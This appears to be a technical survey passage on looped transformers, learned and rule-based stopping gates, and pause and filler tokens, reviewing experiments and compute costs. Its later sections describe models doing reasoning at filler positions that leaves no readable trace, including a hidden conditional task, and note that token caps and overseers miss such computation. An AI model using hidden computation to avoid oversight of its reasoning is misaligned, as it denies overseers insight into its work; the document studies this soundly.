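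Four loops are then equivalent to about 1.9 different blocks, and eight to about 2.6. Doubling the loop count doubles the compute used by the looped part but raises the equivalent number of blocks by only 38%. In an example from Schwethelm and colleagues, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

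The looped models did worse than the ordinary ones at all six training budgets, and the gap grew with the number of loops. The gap persisted in a check at about 20 times the largest of those budgets. φ depends on the design. Passing two parallel streams of hidden states between loops, instead of one, raised it to 0.65, while tracing the training error back through only the last half of the loops lowered it to 0.38. Huginn's training used a similar shortcut, which may have made its loops less useful. However, the law was fitted to at most eight loops, so it can't be trusted at 32.

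φ was higher than 0.46 on tests of stored knowledge and reading comprehension, but still below 1. On math word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences between looped and ordinary models were no larger than the variation between training runs. The arithmetic experiment with Ouro's design suggests that loops may help more with reasoning than with predicting text, but these models were too small to show whether that is true.

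Prairie and colleagues also compared models at equal training computation, and their results were more favorable to looping. At their largest budget for 140-million-parameter models, the best looped model scored 16.2 on Core and the unlooped one scored 15.0. For 370-million-parameter models, the scores were 20.1 and 18.1. At the smallest budgets, the unlooped models did better.

The two papers differ in how they let the unlooped model use its share of the computation. Prairie and colleagues kept the parameter count fixed, so the model could only be trained on more text, which helps a small model less and less. Schwethelm and colleagues let the unlooped model have more layers, and it outperformed the looped one. Looping is thus a reasonable way to use more computation when memory limits the size of the model, but it is a poor substitute for more parameters, at least for predicting text.

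### Why later loops add less

The clearest case of too many loops comes from LoopCoder-v2, the coding models that did best with two overlapped loops. Yang and colleagues trained models with the same number of parameters on the same 18 trillion tokens, and ran each with the loop count it was trained with. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in software projects, the models with one, two, three and four loops scored 43.0%, 64.4%, 27.6% and 22.4%. Their averages over ten benchmarks were 38.0, 46.5, 36.9 and 34.3. On both measures, adding a third loop lowered the score by more than adding the second had raised it.

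Ordinary loops may not behave this way, because they don't have to work from a neighboring token's state. Yang and colleagues estimate that the harm from this mismatch is 30 to 45 times the benefit of each extra loop. That ratio means little, since it is a distance between hidden states divided by a difference between probability distributions. They also had only one model for each loop count, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

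Yang and colleagues' measurements inside the four-loop model are more informative. The third loop moved the hidden state about half as far as the second, and each of these loops partly reversed the previous loop's change. The fourth loop again moved the hidden state a long way, but the tokens' states became more alike, and Yang and colleagues interpret this loop as mainly preparing the output.

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) studied ordinary loops in a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2, looping three groups of layers separately. Within each group, the change to the hidden state shrank quickly over the first five to ten loops. Successive changes also pointed in increasingly different directions, so the state curved around a small region. Moving to the next group, which has its own weights, changed the state much more.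 In this model, repeating the same weights mostly refined the state.

A small change can still matter if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and Pappone and colleagues did not measure how accuracy depends on the loop count. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on how often extra loops change an answer. They asked Ouro whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora meant the same thing, and recorded its answer after every loop. The answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed on 551 pairs, and those after loops 2 and 4 on only 361. Ouro was trained with four loops, and almost all its answers stayed the same from the fourth loop onward.

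Training seems to determine where this point lies. Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae models with average loop counts between 2 and 12, then ran them with up to 24. In every case the improvement leveled off near the training average. The error on unseen text closely followed the formula

error = floor + Z × e^(−z × r/μ)

where μ is the average loop count used in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. The distance to the floor depends on the ratio r/μ. If a model trained with four loops is nearly at its best after four, one trained with 12 needs about 12 to get equally close. Training with more loops can lower the floor, but it also spreads the work out, so each loop contributes less. Someone who increases r only at run time gets closer to the floor but can't lower it.

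### Problems longer than those in training

Running more loops than a model used in training can help when a task repeats the same step, because a longer problem then only needs more repetitions. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained small looped transformers, with a core of under 1 million parameters, on three such tasks.

In the first, the model had to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Attention could only pass information between directly connected points, so each loop advanced the search by one link. The model trained on paths of one to five links, using five to eight loops. It then solved paths of up to eight links perfectly when given enough loops, but did no better than chance with one loop too few. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many parameters scored 77% on six links and did no better than chance on eight.

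At ten links, the looped model also fell to chance, no matter how many loops it ran. Doubling the width of its hidden state raised accuracy at ten links to 84%, so the limit was partly how much the model could keep track of. Extra loops up to 20 did little harm, probably because a gate makes the model keep most of its old state unless it has learned to change it.

The second task was to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions. After training on expressions up to eight levels deep, the looped model still got more than 90% right at 14 levels. Its accuracy did not drop when it ran 24 loops, although it had trained with at most 16. An ordinary transformer with 6.4 times as many parameters did slightly better on the deeper expressions, scoring 97% to the looped model's 95%, so on this task looping saved parameters but did not let the model solve anything the larger transformer couldn't.

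The third task is closest to ordinary language. The model read shuffled sentences about who is whose parent, mixed with irrelevant ones, and had to judge a claim about how two people were related. It trained on chains of two to five relations. On chains of five, accuracy rose from 70% with one loop to 82% with 12. On chains of six and seven, it stayed above 66% (guessing gives 50%), and by nine it was close to chance. Running 16 to 20 loops made no difference.

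How the model trains also matters. Chen normally scored only the answer after the last loop in training. When the model also had to answer after every earlier loop, it learned shortcuts. It got 65 to 69% of 12-link questions right after a single loop, although no information could have crossed the network by then, and it never learned to solve ten links. Ouro also learned to predict the next token after every loop. That may be one reason it gains nothing from loops beyond four, though Chen's model was far simpler.

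*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studied looped models that have to combine facts stored in their weights. More loops at run time let the models follow longer chains of facts than they had seen in training. Unlike Chen's models, they got worse with too many loops, which kept them from solving very long chains.

### How much capability the extra computation has bought

In the published language models, changing r makes a large difference up to roughly the number of loops used in training and very little after that. Going from two loops to four nearly doubles Ouro's computation and raises its MMLU score by 7 points in both model sizes. Going from four to eight doubles the computation again but worsens its results. Going from 8 to 32 loops multiplies Huginn's computation by 3.7 and raises its SciQ score by about 2 points.

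The returns are small partly because many test questions don't need long serial calculations. A factual question is easy if the model has stored the fact, and extra loops can't supply it otherwise. When a question does need serial calculation, extra loops help only if the model has learned a step worth repeating. Chen's network task is built around such a step, so each loop helps until the number of loops reaches the length of the path. Ordinary text rarely reduces to one repeated step, and the shrinking updates suggest that a trained model soon runs out of useful computation to do, though every further loop takes as much compute as the first.

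In the one direct comparison here, written reasoning brought a larger gain than an extra loop. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the second loop raised LoopCoder-v2's score from 27% to 35%. When Yang and colleagues also trained the two-loop model to write out its reasoning before answering, it reached 62%. An output-token cap would limit the gain from written reasoning but not the gain from the second loop.

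## Stopping rules: how depth is chosen for each token

The comparisons in the previous section gave every token the same number of loops. The developer may fix that number in training, as Yang and colleagues did for each LoopCoder-v2 model, or the operator may set it at run time, as with Huginn. The number can also vary by token. Some models use a fixed rule that checks after each loop whether anything is still changing, and others use an exit gate, a small learned component that estimates whether to stop. Both methods compare a number with a threshold that the operator can change without retraining the model.

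Exit gates go back to *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), which added a "halting unit" to an older kind of network. After each step, the unit outputs a probability, and the network stops once these probabilities add up to almost 1, as Pagadala explains in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026). Training penalizes computation time to encourage faster solutions. The developer has to set the size of this penalty by hand, and the network's behavior is quite sensitive to it.

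### Stopping when the loops agree

The simplest rule needs no training:

1. Run two loops.
2. Measure how much the hidden state, or the predicted distribution over next tokens, changed in the latest loop.
3. If the change is below a threshold, stop and produce the token. Otherwise, run another loop and return to step 2, up to a maximum.

For Huginn, Geiping and colleagues had the model stop looping when the KL divergence between successive distributions fell below 0.0005. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. This rule requires the model to convert its state into scores after every loop, a step that comparing hidden states avoids.

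Schwethelm and colleagues applied the hidden-state version to Huginn on GSM8K, with at most 16 loops. It gave higher accuracy than a fixed loop count equal to its average, and Huginn still performed well at an average of about eight loops. But a small change doesn't prove that the model has finished, as the large change in LoopCoder-v2's fourth loop showed.

### Ouro's exit gate

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes Ouro's gate, which reads the hidden state after each loop t and outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping now if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is therefore

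pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

The last loop receives the remaining probability. The stopping rule deterministically picks the first loop at which the running total p₁ + p₂ + … reaches a threshold q.

The next table works through two invented tokens, one easy and one hard.

| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy token: gate output λ | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | not needed |
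| Easy token: probability of stopping here | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Easy token: accumulated probability | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Hard token: gate output λ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | not needed |
| Hard token: probability of stopping here | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Hard token: accumulated probability | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.5, the easy token stops after loop 1 and the hard one after loop 3. With q = 0.8, they stop after loops 2 and 4.

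Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 700 easy tokens and 300 hard ones. At q = 0.8, it takes an average of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 loops per token. An equally long answer with 300 easy and 700 hard tokens averages 3.4. If each loop uses 2.5 billion FLOPs, roughly the figure for the smaller Ouro model, the two answers take 6.5 and 8.5 trillion FLOPs. Lowering q to 0.5 reduces the averages to 1.6 and 2.4 loops, and the totals to 4 and 6 trillion FLOPs.

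Ouro's gate learns in two stages. In the first, it trains together with the language model to minimize

loss = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄ − β × H(p)

where ℓₜ is the error in predicting the next token after loop t. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are equal, and β sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the gate would come to choose the last loop every time. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate shifts probability toward them. They then count for more in training and improve further, which attracts still more probability.

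In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token, they calculate how much the latest loop reduced the prediction error, and turn this improvement I into a target probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. No improvement gives 0.44, the lowest possible value, so even a useless loop produces only a mild push toward stopping. The target also looks at one loop at a time. If a loop doesn't improve the prediction itself but prepares a later improvement, it still counts as a reason to stop.

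On MMLU, the smaller Ouro model with this gate scored 66% at an average of 2.5 loops. With only the first stage of gate training, it scored about 64%. A simpler rule, which stops looping when the hidden state changes little, came within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that even the first-stage gate is much better than a fixed loop count, but its advantage is small at an average of 2.5 loops. Randomly giving half the questions two loops and the other half three should score about 63.6%, the midpoint of the model's scores for two and three loops. The second stage appears to provide most of the benefit at that average.

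### Running to a stated budget

LoopFormer (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) has no gate. The user chooses a number of loops M, up to a maximum L, and the model applies M loops to every token. The model also receives information about this budget, so it can make larger changes per loop when it has fewer loops.

The model treats its computation as running from time 0 to time 1. Before each loop, it receives the current time and the size of the next step, which is 1/8 for a budget of eight equal loops or 1/2 for two. Small networks convert these two numbers into factors that scale the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP.

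In training, every batch of text goes through the model twice, once with all L loops and once with a randomly chosen smaller number of steps, which may be unequal. The training loss combines three terms:

loss = error of the long run + 0.1 × error of the short run + 0.1 × difference between their final states

The third term adjusts only the short run, pulling its result toward that of the long run.

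Ciccone and colleagues tested LoopFormer with three layers and up to eight loops. At eight loops, it reached a perplexity of 10.3 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 10.9 for a plain looped model and 9.5 for an ordinary 24-layer model with the same computation per token. A looped model trained for simple early exit scored 11.7 with four loops and 11.6 with eight, so the last four loops barely improved its predictions. Training for early exit can thus reduce the harm from stopping early by making the later loops nearly useless.

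### Whether gates spend loops where they help

In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate gate for each loop. A single gate for all loops was unstable and often stopped either almost every token at once or almost none. In models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the separate gates reduced computation from four times that of an ordinary model to 3.7 or 3.8 times. Perplexity stayed the same, but average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

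Tokens that ran all four loops were the hardest to predict on average, and those that stopped after two were the easiest. This alone doesn't show that the extra loops helped, since a token can be hard to predict because many continuations are plausible. A better test compared the gates with fixed schedules that stopped the same number of tokens. The gates gave the lowest prediction error, so they were better at selecting which tokens to stop.

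The evidence for Ouro's gate is weaker. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) compared it with simple rules, such as stopping when the model is confident or its state has settled. They tested both Ouro sizes on six benchmarks and compared the gate with the best simple rule in each of the 12 cases. The simple rule was more accurate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. On HellaSwag, the smaller Ouro scored 72.8% using 3.94 loops with the gate and 72.9% using 3.13 loops with a simple rule. Many of the other differences were small, and each came from a single run.

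To find out why gates may do poorly, Popescu and colleagues trained small models on the nested arithmetic task that Zhu and colleagues used. Some models were trained jointly with a gate, as in Ouro's first stage. Others had no gate and learned to answer after every loop, with fixed weights that favored early loops. Using a simple confidence rule to stop, the models without gates reached 99% accuracy at an average of about 1.6 loops. Models trained with gates needed 2.8 to 3.6 loops to reach 95%, and under the same preference for early loops they never reached 98%.

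Popescu and colleagues found that new gates worked well when added to the frozen models trained with fixed weights, but did not help the models trained jointly with a gate. Training jointly with a gate had therefore interfered with what the model learned to do in each loop. Fixed weights can also cause problems. In Chen's path-finding task, training a model to answer after every loop taught it shortcuts.

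*Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) trains the model and the stopping gate separately. It trains the model's early loops to match the final prediction of a frozen copy of the model. Because the loops share weights, this training affects every loop, so the method also keeps the current final prediction close to the frozen copy's. Training the gate leaves the model unchanged. The gate is trained to stop once an early prediction agrees with the final one, with a penalty for each extra loop. It therefore learns to detect when more loops would not change the prediction, which can happen even when the prediction is wrong.

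Pagadala found that the ranking of stopping methods can depend on how one chooses the threshold. He compared Ouro's gate with a small classifier trained to predict whether the answer would still change, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. When the threshold only had to keep the measured accuracy loss on development questions within one percentage point, the gate saved 36% of the loops on new questions and the classifier saved 34%. When the upper end of the estimated loss also had to stay within one point, the gate saved 19% and the classifier 24%. Stopping when successive loops gave similar answer probabilities also saved 24%, without any training.

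The thresholds from the looser rule broke the one-point limit on the new questions in five of six cases. Even the stricter rule could fail on an unfamiliar task. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, the classifier stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

### Missing cache entries

Stopping early creates a problem for later tokens. Suppose token 10 stops after loop 2 and token 11 continues to loop 3. In a model with a separate KV cache for each loop, token 11 should attend to token 10's keys and values from loop 3, but the model never computed them. Running loop 3 for token 10 would produce them, but would also add back the computation that stopping early avoided.

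A common solution is to copy the keys and values from the token's last completed loop into the empty places. Schwethelm and colleagues report that this generally preserves accuracy. Song and colleagues reuse old entries in the same way during both training and use, so that the conditions match. A single cache shared by all loops has no empty places, but not every model works well with one.

Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, studied a more severe version of this problem in looped Mamba models. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text instead of a KV cache, and each loop has its own summary. When a token skips a loop, that loop's summary never includes the token. In a 370-million-parameter model, perplexity rose from about 12 to nearly 600 at some thresholds. After further training with skipped updates, the model could skip about half of its loops while perplexity stayed within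 3 to 4% of its value with all loops.

Pagadala found that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token, so no entries are missing, and uses the gate only to choose which loop's result to read. In a log of the chosen loops, the gate would appear to save computation, but the code does as much computation as it would without a gate.

Skipping loops also complicates generation for several users at once, because GPUs work best when many tokens go through the same layers together. Schwethelm and colleagues wrote software that regroups tokens after each loop and fills the free places in the batch with new ones. With Ouro, at selected thresholds, the software generated 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens per second as running all four loops, though the prompt still went through every loop.

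Time saved can be a poor measure of computation saved. One of Yu and colleagues' models stopped after an average of 2.76 of its four loops, which should have made it 1.45 times as fast. When measured, it was 1.29 times as fast processing 16 texts together and no faster processing one text at a time.

### Equal lengths, unequal costs

The number of loops per token varied in a processing log from Schwethelm and colleagues. Ouro generated tokens for 64 chat requests at once, one token per request in each round. In the first round, one token stopped after two loops, 29 after three and 34 after four, for a total of 225 loops. The next two rounds took 191 and 183 loops. The first round therefore took 23% more loops than the third to produce the same number of tokens.

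The average number of loops also changes with the task, even at a fixed threshold. Pagadala's classifier averaged 2.8 loops on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 2.1 on Social IQa. Ouro's gate averaged fewer loops on PIQA (3.5) than on Social IQa (3.9). A conversion rate between tokens and FLOPs measured on one task can therefore be wrong for another.

An operator also cannot reliably predict how much compute a token will use. Schwethelm and colleagues trained one gate to predict a token's stopping point before the first loop, and it performed poorly. Another gate that predicted stops one loop ahead was about as accurate as the original gate. To measure the compute used for a finished answer, someone has to count the loops the software ran.

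A maximum loop count, r_max, still limits how much computation an answer can take. Excluding attention's comparisons and the prompt, an answer takes the least computation if every token stops after one loop and the most if every token runs r_max loops. The upper limit is almost four times the lower one for Ouro with a maximum of four loops, and 16.5 times for Huginn with a maximum of 32. The upper limit holds whatever the gate does, provided that the software enforces r_max. The maximum also limits serial depth. The smaller Ouro has 24 layers, so with up to four loops per token it can run at most 96,000 layers in series while it writes 1,000 tokens.

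## Pause tokens and filler tokens

A transformer without loops can also do more computation before it answers if extra tokens, even meaningless ones, are placed between the question and the answer. A pause token is a special token that a model learns in training to use for extra computation. A filler token is ordinary but irrelevant text, such as a dot or a number in a counting sequence.

### How a dot can do useful work

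At first, the hidden state at a dot contains no information about the question. Attention then adds information from the question, and later positions, including the one that produces the answer, can use what the layers compute at the dot.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, studied a puzzle that dots can divide up among themselves. The model receives a list of two-digit items and has to decide whether any three of them add up to 00, adding each digit separately and dropping carries. Suppose the items are A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. A transformer can give each pair its own dot:

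| | Dot 1 | Dot 2 | Dot 3 | Dot 4 | Dot 5 | Dot 6 | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer adds a pair | A+B = 11 | A+C = 74 | A+D = 28 | B+C = 83 | B+D = 37 | C+D = 90 | |
| The next looks for a third item that makes 00 | none | none | none | D | C | B | |
| A later layer reads all the dots | | | | | | | Yes |

A longer list needs more filler dots but no more layers. Each step that uses an earlier result needs a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of such steps can be, however many dots there are.

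*Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compares pause tokens with written reasoning. If a model with L layers reads K tokens and then M pause tokens, each layer does K + M computations in parallel, but the serial depth is still L. If the model instead writes M tokens of reasoning, the depth rises to about M × L.

Unlike a written reasoning step, a filler dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer, even when the model generates it. Proofs about padding likewise show that filler cannot replace written steps on inherently serial problems.

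### Early failures, and training that helped

Language models in 2023 generally did not benefit from this extra room for computation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, replacing its written reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written for the question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on some. On algebra word problems, written reasoning had raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler either.

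Goyal and colleagues thought models might have to learn to use the extra positions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, inserting copies of a new pause token at random places so that they made up 10% of each sequence. They did not train the model to predict the pause tokens. They then fine-tuned it on each of nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pause tokens after the question, and ignored its output until it had processed the last pause.

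This model beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks, although it had seen 10% less real text. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage, and by 8 points on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. On GSM8K, its score rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. These figures use whichever number of pauses worked better on each task, which makes the gains look slightly larger.

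Adding pauses only during finetuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and a worse score on GSM8K. Dots had no effect on the ordinary model's performance. On GSM8K, 10 pauses improved the score, but 50 brought it back down to the ordinary model's.

Pfau and colleagues trained a far smaller model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. On lists of 12 items, the model with filler dots before its answer got every test question right. A model that answered immediately got 66% right, close to chance on this task, even after five times as many training steps.

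In a second puzzle, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the items were scrambled by a rule that appeared only at the end of the prompt. The filler repeated the scrambled items with dots between them. The best runs scored 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps.

The model needed a special kind of training data to learn to use the dots. For the first puzzle, half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained the written-out sum of every pair, which the model could also compute in parallel. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one that answered immediately. When later steps in the written examples depended on earlier ones, the model failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. Much of the reasoning in ordinary text also has dependent steps, so it was unclear whether a language model could learn to use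 dots from it.

### Larger models that use filler without special training

By the end of 2025, several commercial models could use filler tokens, though there is no sign that anyone had trained them to. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on two sets of problems. The first contains 907 mostly easy math competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school competition, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests. The second contains computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99.

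Each prompt included ten solved examples and told the model to answer immediately with just a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the model's reply with "Answer:" so the model could not start by reasoning. Each prompt presented the problem alone, followed by a counting sequence, or followed by more copies of the problem. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Competition: problem once | Filler to 300 | Problem 5 times | Arithmetic: problem once | Filler to 100 | Problem 10 times |
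|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

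GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's small models Haiku 3 and Haiku 4.5 showed no statistically significant gain from filler or repetition on either set. A model's age does not fully explain this, because Claude 3 Opus, which is older than several of them, rose from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems when the prompt repeated the problem.

Gemini 3 Pro's drop on arithmetic is odd, because the same kind of filler helped it on the competition problems, and repeating the problem raised its arithmetic score to 68.3%. Greenblatt doesn't explain the drop. Filler can disrupt a model's behavior as well as give it room to compute, so a bad result with one kind of filler doesn't show that a model can't use extra positions.

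For Opus 4.5, the filler itself seems to matter more than the instructions about it. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, the model solved 45.8% of the competition problems, about the same as with neither. When the prompt contained filler but didn't explain it, the model solved 50.4%. Dots and lorem ipsum, a standard dummy text, worked about as well as counting.

The gains soon leveled off. On arithmetic, counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5 to 56.5%, and counting to 1,000 gave a lower score (55.5%) than counting to 100. In a larger run, stating the problem twice raised accuracy from 46.2% to 55.1% and stating it five times raised it to 59.9%, but stating it 40 times gave no further improvement. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 reached 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so filler provided only a small part of the gain from written reasoning.

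Greenblatt notes that both sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and that filler might help only with arithmetic. Other tests suggest that filler also helps models combine facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes Greenblatt's later experiment on questions that chain several facts, in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

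### Why repeating the problem can work better

A second copy of a problem adds positions, as filler does, but it also lets the model process the beginning of the problem with access to the end. This works because a position can attend only to what comes before it, and the whole first copy comes before every position in the second.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this with seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Repeating the whole prompt once significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The largest gains were on artificial tasks such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not help. The models were told not to use a separate reasoning mode, but they could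 still write some working before the answer, so the results are weaker evidence about hidden computation than Greenblatt's.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) had found no gain from repeating questions from three factual and reading-comprehension datasets. It repeated only the question, whereas Leviathan and colleagues repeated the entire prompt. These kinds of questions may also require less reasoning.

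### Results from 2026

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 newer models. They closely reproduced Greenblatt's arithmetic result with Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% when it counted to 100. On multiplying two four-digit numbers, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. GPT-5.5 already solved at least 98% of each set without filler, so it had little room to improve. That score fits *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe models' growing ability to solve tasks without written reasoning.

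The largest apparent gain, from 62% to 92% for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not reliable. Baherwani and colleagues could not supply the start of this model's answer, and it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its outputs despite the instructions. They discarded those outputs, and the few that remained were probably for easier questions. Opus 4.5 had the same problem when it was free to write before answering, and it scored 67% on the remaining outputs, compared with 57% when it had to answer immediately.

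The kind of filler mattered more for some models than for Opus 4.5. A locally run Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler and almost none after a list of animal names. The names caused it to write very long outputs instead of using the short answer format, so the drop is weak evidence about its ability to multiply.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model do a second task that leaves no trace in the text. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers, but to reply "N/A" if the result was odd. With counting to 100 as filler, the model followed this rule for 44.5% of the odd results, up from 33.5% without filler, and it multiplied just as accurately when the result was even. Filler did not significantly improve performance on harder rules, such as one about remainders after division by three. The filler text was the same for every problem,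 so a reader could not tell from it whether the model was checking the rule.

Training models to use filler better has proved difficult. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but the training produced no lasting advantage from filler in later tests. Goyal and colleagues had succeeded by including pauses throughout the original training, which takes much more compute to repeat on a large model.

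### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on chains of simple equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 had gained almost nothing in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues converted the hidden states at the dots into scores for the vocabulary, as the model normally does only after its last layer. The first number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. The sum was missing when the model answered incorrectly, though both numbers were often present.

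They then tested whether the model uses what it stores at the dots. They took 500 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair asked the model to add the same number to a different fact, and replaced the keys and values at 100 dots in one question with those from the other. On average, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It became the model's answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore affect the answer, but the model doesn't rely on them alone.

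For the equations, the intermediate results appeared in the same layer order with and without filler. Filler spread a single pass through the layers over more positions, as in the table of dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

Filler can improve accuracy even when the model does no work on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples and blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Filler still helped, even though its positions could no longer contain information about the problem. It may have changed how the answer position distributed its attention, or just moved the answer to a different place in the sequence. An accuracy gain alone is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning. The experiments that swapped stored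 results give stronger evidence, but only for the models and tasks they tested.

### What a token cap counts

A user or program can put filler tokens in the prompt, or the model can generate them. The computation is nearly the same either way, but an output-token cap counts only the filler tokens the model generates.

Take the model with 10 billion parameters and 40 layers from earlier examples, a question of 100 tokens and an answer of ten. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting to 100 takes about 200 tokens, so counting to 300 takes about 600. Leaving out attention's comparisons between positions, the 2N rule gives:

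| Arrangement | Input tokens | Output tokens | FLOPs | Layers in series | Reasoning a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 100 | 10 | 2.2 trillion | 400 | None |
| Filler in the prompt | 700 | 10 | 14.2 trillion | 400 | None |
| Filler that the model writes | 100 | 610 | 14.2 trillion | 400 | None |
| Written reasoning of the same length | 100 | 610 | 14.2 trillion | 24,400 | 600 tokens |

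The third row counts only layers that can build on each other's results. The model makes 610 passes through its stack, but fixed filler tokens carry no results from one pass to the next.

An output-token cap of 50 would allow the filler in the prompt but block the filler that the model writes, even though both take the same computation. A cap on input and output tokens combined counts both. But it also counts the documents that the model needs to read, so tasks with long documents need a much higher cap, which leaves room for filler when the documents are short.

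Filler helps about as much when the model writes it as when researchers supply it. With the word "pause" repeated many times as filler, Opus 4.5 solved 80.7% of the multiplication problems when Baherwani and colleagues supplied the words and 82.0% when the model wrote them. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler, which it did in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. An output-token cap counts every filler token the model writes, just as it counts written reasoning, but an overseer learns nothing from the filler.

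Filler also takes less time to process in the prompt than to generate in the output, because the GPU can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt did not noticeably delay the answer, except with very long prompts on Anthropic's models. Baherwani and colleagues expect this to give developers a reason to move computation from the output to the prompt. Software can add such text after a user sends a request, so a cap on all tokens has to count everything that reaches the model, including the added text.

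## Latent chain of thought: reasoning in vectors instead of words

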